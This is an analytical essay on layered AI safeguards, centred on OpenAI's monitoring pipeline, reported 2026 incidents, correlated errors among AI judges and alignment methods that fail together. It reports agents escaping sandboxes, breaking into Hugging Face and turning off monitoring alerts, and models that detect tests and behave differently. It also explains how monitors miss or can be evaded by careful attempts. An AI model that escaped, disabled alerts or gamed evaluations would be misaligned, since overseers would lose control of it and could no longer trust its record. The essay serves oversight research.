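In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since published several accounts of its safeguards. One of them, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes several layers of protection, including a safety review before a model can move from research to employee use and another before its public release.

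OpenAI also wants to make safety cases for its models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have used them for a long time. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company's guidelines of September 2026 rest on three safeguards:

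- Alignment training makes the model less likely to attempt something its developers don't want.
- Containment restricts what the model can reach, mainly by running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.
- Monitoring looks for signs of trouble so that someone can intervene.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

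Writing a safety case can force a company to work out what each safeguard would have to do if the others failed, though the case is only an argument and can't stop anything by itself. The answer depends on which output is being considered. A command from the model reaches an outside computer only if alignment training hasn't prevented the attempt and containment doesn't block it. Monitoring often comes too late to affect that output, but it flanks alignment training and containment for a later one, the model's continued use of the outside computer.

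How much OpenAI relies on each safeguard changes over time. During training, when OpenAI knows less about a model's alignment, it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring. Once the model has wider access, containment has to allow more, so alignment matters more.

The monitoring system has several stages. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how detectors that need little compute first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. When they flag a case, an AI reviewer reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a further stage on sensitive work compares the record with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

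For the output "a person receives an alert", this design is conjunctive, because each stage has to pass the case on. If three stages each pass on 95% of real problems, independently, a person hears about only

0.95³ ≈ 86%

of them. In return, people see far fewer false alarms. If the detectors flag 10% of harmless activity, the reviewer passes on 2% of that and the investigator 5% of the remainder, only one harmless case in 10,000 reaches a person.

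OpenAI has two ways to reduce the misses. The most important training runs skip the detectors and go straight to the reviewer, which in this example would raise the share of problems that reach a person to 90%. Elsewhere, the company sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the detectors didn't flag. If the detectors were blind to some new kind of misbehaviour, a single instance would have only a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. But if it happened 100 times, the chance that at least one instance did would be

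1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

Random sampling is therefore a good way to discover a bad habit and a poor way to catch a single disastrous act.

The reviewer reads the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before acting. This helps only if the model writes down what matters. In OpenAI's example, a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

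For this reason, The Indian Express reports, the automated graders that score a model during training shouldn't see its reasoning under the guidelines. If a model lost marks for writing down a plan to cheat, it might learn to omit the plan rather than stop cheating, and alignment training would then have disabled the monitor meant to back it up.

### The escape in September

On 20 September 2026, a model in training exploited a configuration error and reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI meant to isolate. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models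 for 11 days.

Monitoring didn't prevent the model from reaching the internet, but it helped limit what happened afterwards. In July, OpenAI had lacked a working second mechanism of this kind once the agents were out of their sandbox. Diario TI notes that the company's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't active during the evaluations in which the Hugging Face attack began.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity from July with its new monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself and nobody has published an independent check. It had also expanded the monitors in response to the July incident, so the replay is weaker evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar one. The September alert is better evidence because that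 incident was new.

An alert is useful only if someone stops the activity in time. Under a rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff who receive a highest-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If such an alert came 15 minutes after an AI agent escaped, the agent might run for 45 minutes before staff paused it.

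IT之家 describes Control Room, a system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project having a working off switch.

Almost all the delay therefore comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend an alert that can pause a run automatically. Pausing automatically would save up to half an hour in this example, but every false alarm would stop some legitimate work.

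### Who can refuse, and who pays

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, lists four things a person "in the loop" needs for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. Oversight also depends on who bears the cost of a check, because that party has a reason to weaken it.

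Governments could provide a check from outside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to evaluate advanced models before release. But CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline.

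| Check | Can it stop the system alone? | What information does it get? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitors and on-call staff | Yes, staff can pause the activity | The model's internal activity, reasoning and use of tools | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's safety review between stages | Yes, a model needs it to advance | Tests of the model and its safeguards | OpenAI |
| CAISI's evaluation under the framework | No | Its own tests of the model before release | The government, and the developer while it waits |

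Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, an activity should stop if staff can't reach a conclusion in time, but under the framework, a model can go on sale if CAISI can't reach one by the deadline. An overworked evaluator would therefore weaken the framework, while an overworked safety team at OpenAI should cause more pauses. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that CAISI's evaluation would constrain developers only to the extent that its staff and tools could keep up with every major release.

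OpenAI's internal checks can block activity, but they all depend on the same company. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and a pause delays products. Most of the people who benefit from avoiding an accident bear neither burden. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies will therefore invest too little in resilience. False alarms make this worse because they reduce confidence in a safeguard and create pressure to relax it.

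Competition can weaken the safeguards of several companies at once. Mengesha points out that Anthropic, another leading developer, has allowed for lowering its required safeguards if a competitor reaches the same capability without them. One company's carelessness could then lead others to lower their safeguards, so a second developer with its own safety policy is only a partial backup for the first.

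An outside auditor would have less of this problem. A yearly audit would be far too slow to stop an escaped agent, but it could check that a monitoring system works, as a mechanic checks a reserve circuit. Before July, an auditor who asked which evaluations the monitors covered might have found that they missed some. An evaluator who worked inside the company all year could find such gaps sooner. Either would need the authority to halt the work in order to do more than report the gaps, and neither should depend on the company's goodwill for access or pay.

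OpenAI has urged Congress to require testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports for the most advanced AI systems, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI argues that the federal government should lead the testing because no state can fully match its expertise, resources and access.

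This is a good reason to have a federal evaluator, but not to have only one. If a single national regime replaced the states' powers, a failure at CAISI would leave fewer bodies able to act. A state that couldn't test a model itself could still require an audit or investigate an accident. The drawback of keeping the states' powers is that developers would have to satisfy more authorities, some of which might object for poor reasons. OpenAI has said it will keep supporting state laws until Congress acts.

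### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A monitor that makes the same mistakes as the model it watches will miss the cases where it's most needed. Several research groups have measured how often different models err together.

Simple agreement is a poor measure, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with

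similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in each answer.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because more accurate models were also more similar to the judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

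In one case, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's. But the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% correct compared to the small Qwen model's 41%.

They also compared 130 models, grouped by accuracy, and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. They compared only models from different developers, so copying within one company doesn't explain the trend. The study does not establish the cause of the trend, and it relied on multiple-choice tests, which are very different from an agent's work.

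In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

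Random choice is probably too low a baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But Kim and colleagues also found that accurate models agreed more than inaccurate ones, even after controlling for shared developers. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

Shared errors affected how well one model could judge another. A judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It tended to underrate more accurate models, because it rejected correct answers that differed from its own. When a weaker model supervises an agent, accepting shared errors could let harmful actions through, and rejecting correct decisions could stop the agent needlessly.

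More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different developers, to choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models were right about 92% of the time on average. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. When one model erred, another therefore also erred about 60% of the time. The earlier example of two mechanisms with shared failures assumed only 5%.

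If the three models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. It was right 93% of the time, barely better than one model alone. In another 300 cases about safety, the vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less than the 71% average for a single model.

Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, this is

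n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For the three models it gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly reports that a panel of nine was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, but if their errors were independent, we would expect that to happen on less than one item in the whole test. This is consistent with Li and Hai's results, because shared errors can reduce the value of every vote without changing how many approvals a committee should require.

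Mistakes in the reference answers may exaggerate the problem. When the reference answer is wrong, two judges that are both right count as making the same error. If 3% of the references were wrong and each judge made independent errors on 5% of cases, the two would seem to err together about five times as often as expected by chance. Hossain and colleagues found that random changes to the reference answers hardly affected the correlation for ten less accurate models. But faulty references matter much more for accurate judges, because they make so few errors of their own. Faults on that scale could explain a good part of the factor of 7.7, but not all of it.

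The same study suggests that a worse judge can sometimes be a better backup. If two judges have error rates a and b, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both err is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

The leading models erred on about 8% of cases. Smaller models with openly available weights erred on about 34%, but their errors correlated with those of the leading models at only about 0.07. The table shows what these figures imply if both judges must approve an action, so that a harmful action goes ahead only if both err, and a harmless one is blocked if either errs.

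| Pair of judges | Harmful actions that both approve | Harmless actions that at least one refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models | About 5% | About 11% |
| One leading model and one smaller model | About 4% | About 38% |

The smaller model gives slightly better protection but blocks more than a third of harmless actions. It might be worth using for a few irreversible decisions, or to call in a person instead of blocking the action. These figures come from judging written responses, and the same models may share errors to a different extent when looking for misconduct. OpenAI's monitors also use different kinds of evidence, such as internal activity and network logs, which may help more than a second model reading the same transcript.

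### Alignment methods with the same weaknesses

Alignment training methods can also fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten methods that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. If the methods always fail together, it is one in ten. If 5% of failures are shared, as in the beta-factor example, it would be about one in 200.

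Dung and Mai compared seven methods with seven conditions that could make them fail:

- Safety is too expensive for developers to accept.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to hide their aims.
- AI systems collude.
- Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour spreads to others.
- Judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

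| Method | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another AI model rates the answers using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A strong model learns from a weaker supervisor | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
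| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | People break hard tasks into parts for AI systems, then train a stronger system on the results | 2 | 0 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest mechanisms to add to current training. But the five conditions that could defeat human feedback could also defeat the other two, so a developer that used all three would be much less protected than if the three failed independently.

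Debate and representation engineering make a better pair. In Dung and Mai's table, the only condition that clearly threatens both is good behaviour failing to carry over to new situations. But nobody has yet shown that debate works as a training method for a leading model. Scientist AI and iterated amplification share few weaknesses with the cheap methods, but companies may not use them because they are expensive.

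A condition counts if it creates a non-negligible risk, which could mean 2% or 90%, so the counts shouldn't be read as probabilities. Two methods can also be vulnerable to the same condition and still fail on different occasions. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some judgements are unsettled. For example, they list iterated amplification in their table as free of the risks from hidden aims and collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

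They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve. If models began to resist being switched off, developers could change to a training method that made such resistance less likely. Like any other standby mechanism, this method would need maintenance. If researchers had tried it only on small models years earlier, it might not work when a company suddenly needed it for a large one.

### When the system responds to its safeguards

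Unlike a worn generator, a capable AI system might behave better because someone is watching. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. A good test result may therefore be weak evidence of how the model will act elsewhere, even if the evaluator has full access to its internal workings and training records. In its September guidelines, OpenAI advises developers to track how often models recognise a test and to set limits beyond which work can't proceed.

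An engineer can test a circuit 10,000 times and use the failure rate to predict how it will perform on the next flight, as long as conditions are similar. A failure rate from testing an AI model is a less reliable guide if the model can tell a test from real use, because it may behave differently in each. A monitor's record has the same weakness, because it may include only the misbehaviour that the model didn't conceal.

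In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened and turned off alerts in an internal monitoring system while working on two coding tasks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that the company had no satisfying explanation and was investigating whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. The agents may simply have treated the alerts as an obstacle to finishing the work. Whatever the reason, a monitor that an agent can switch off doesn't reliably flank another safeguard.

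Developers can respond by keeping each safeguard out of the system's reach. The Control Room stop, for example, is separate from the research projects it can halt. The September guidelines also recommend storing records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter, so an agent that behaved deceptively couldn't erase the evidence.

Layering can help even against a system that looks for gaps, because an attempt can fail and give the system away. Suppose each attempt to get past the safeguards succeeds unnoticed with probability s, and triggers an alert that stops the system with probability d. If the system keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance that it eventually succeeds is

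s / (s + d).

If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success and no one is monitoring, a system that keeps trying will eventually succeed. If a monitor catches one attempt in 100, the chance that the system succeeds before it is caught falls to about 1%. So a monitor can be valuable even if it misses nearly every attempt, as long as someone acts on its alerts.

This is the most favourable case, because it assumes the attempts are careless. A more capable system might make only the attempts it expected nobody to notice, and d would then be much lower. Random reviews and evidence from different sources would make it harder for the system to predict which attempts would go unnoticed. The calculation also doesn't help with an act that causes a disaster on the first attempt, so the most dangerous actions need approval beforehand as well as monitoring.

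The safeguards inside a company may still all fail together. Mengesha argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and give too little attention to what to do if it fails. He proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, operators of vital infrastructure and government agencies would record in advance how they would respond to particular emergencies. A cloud company that planned to cut off a runaway system would be one more party able to stop it without help from the others. It would first need a good way to check that the alarm was real, because the same computers might hold a hospital's records.
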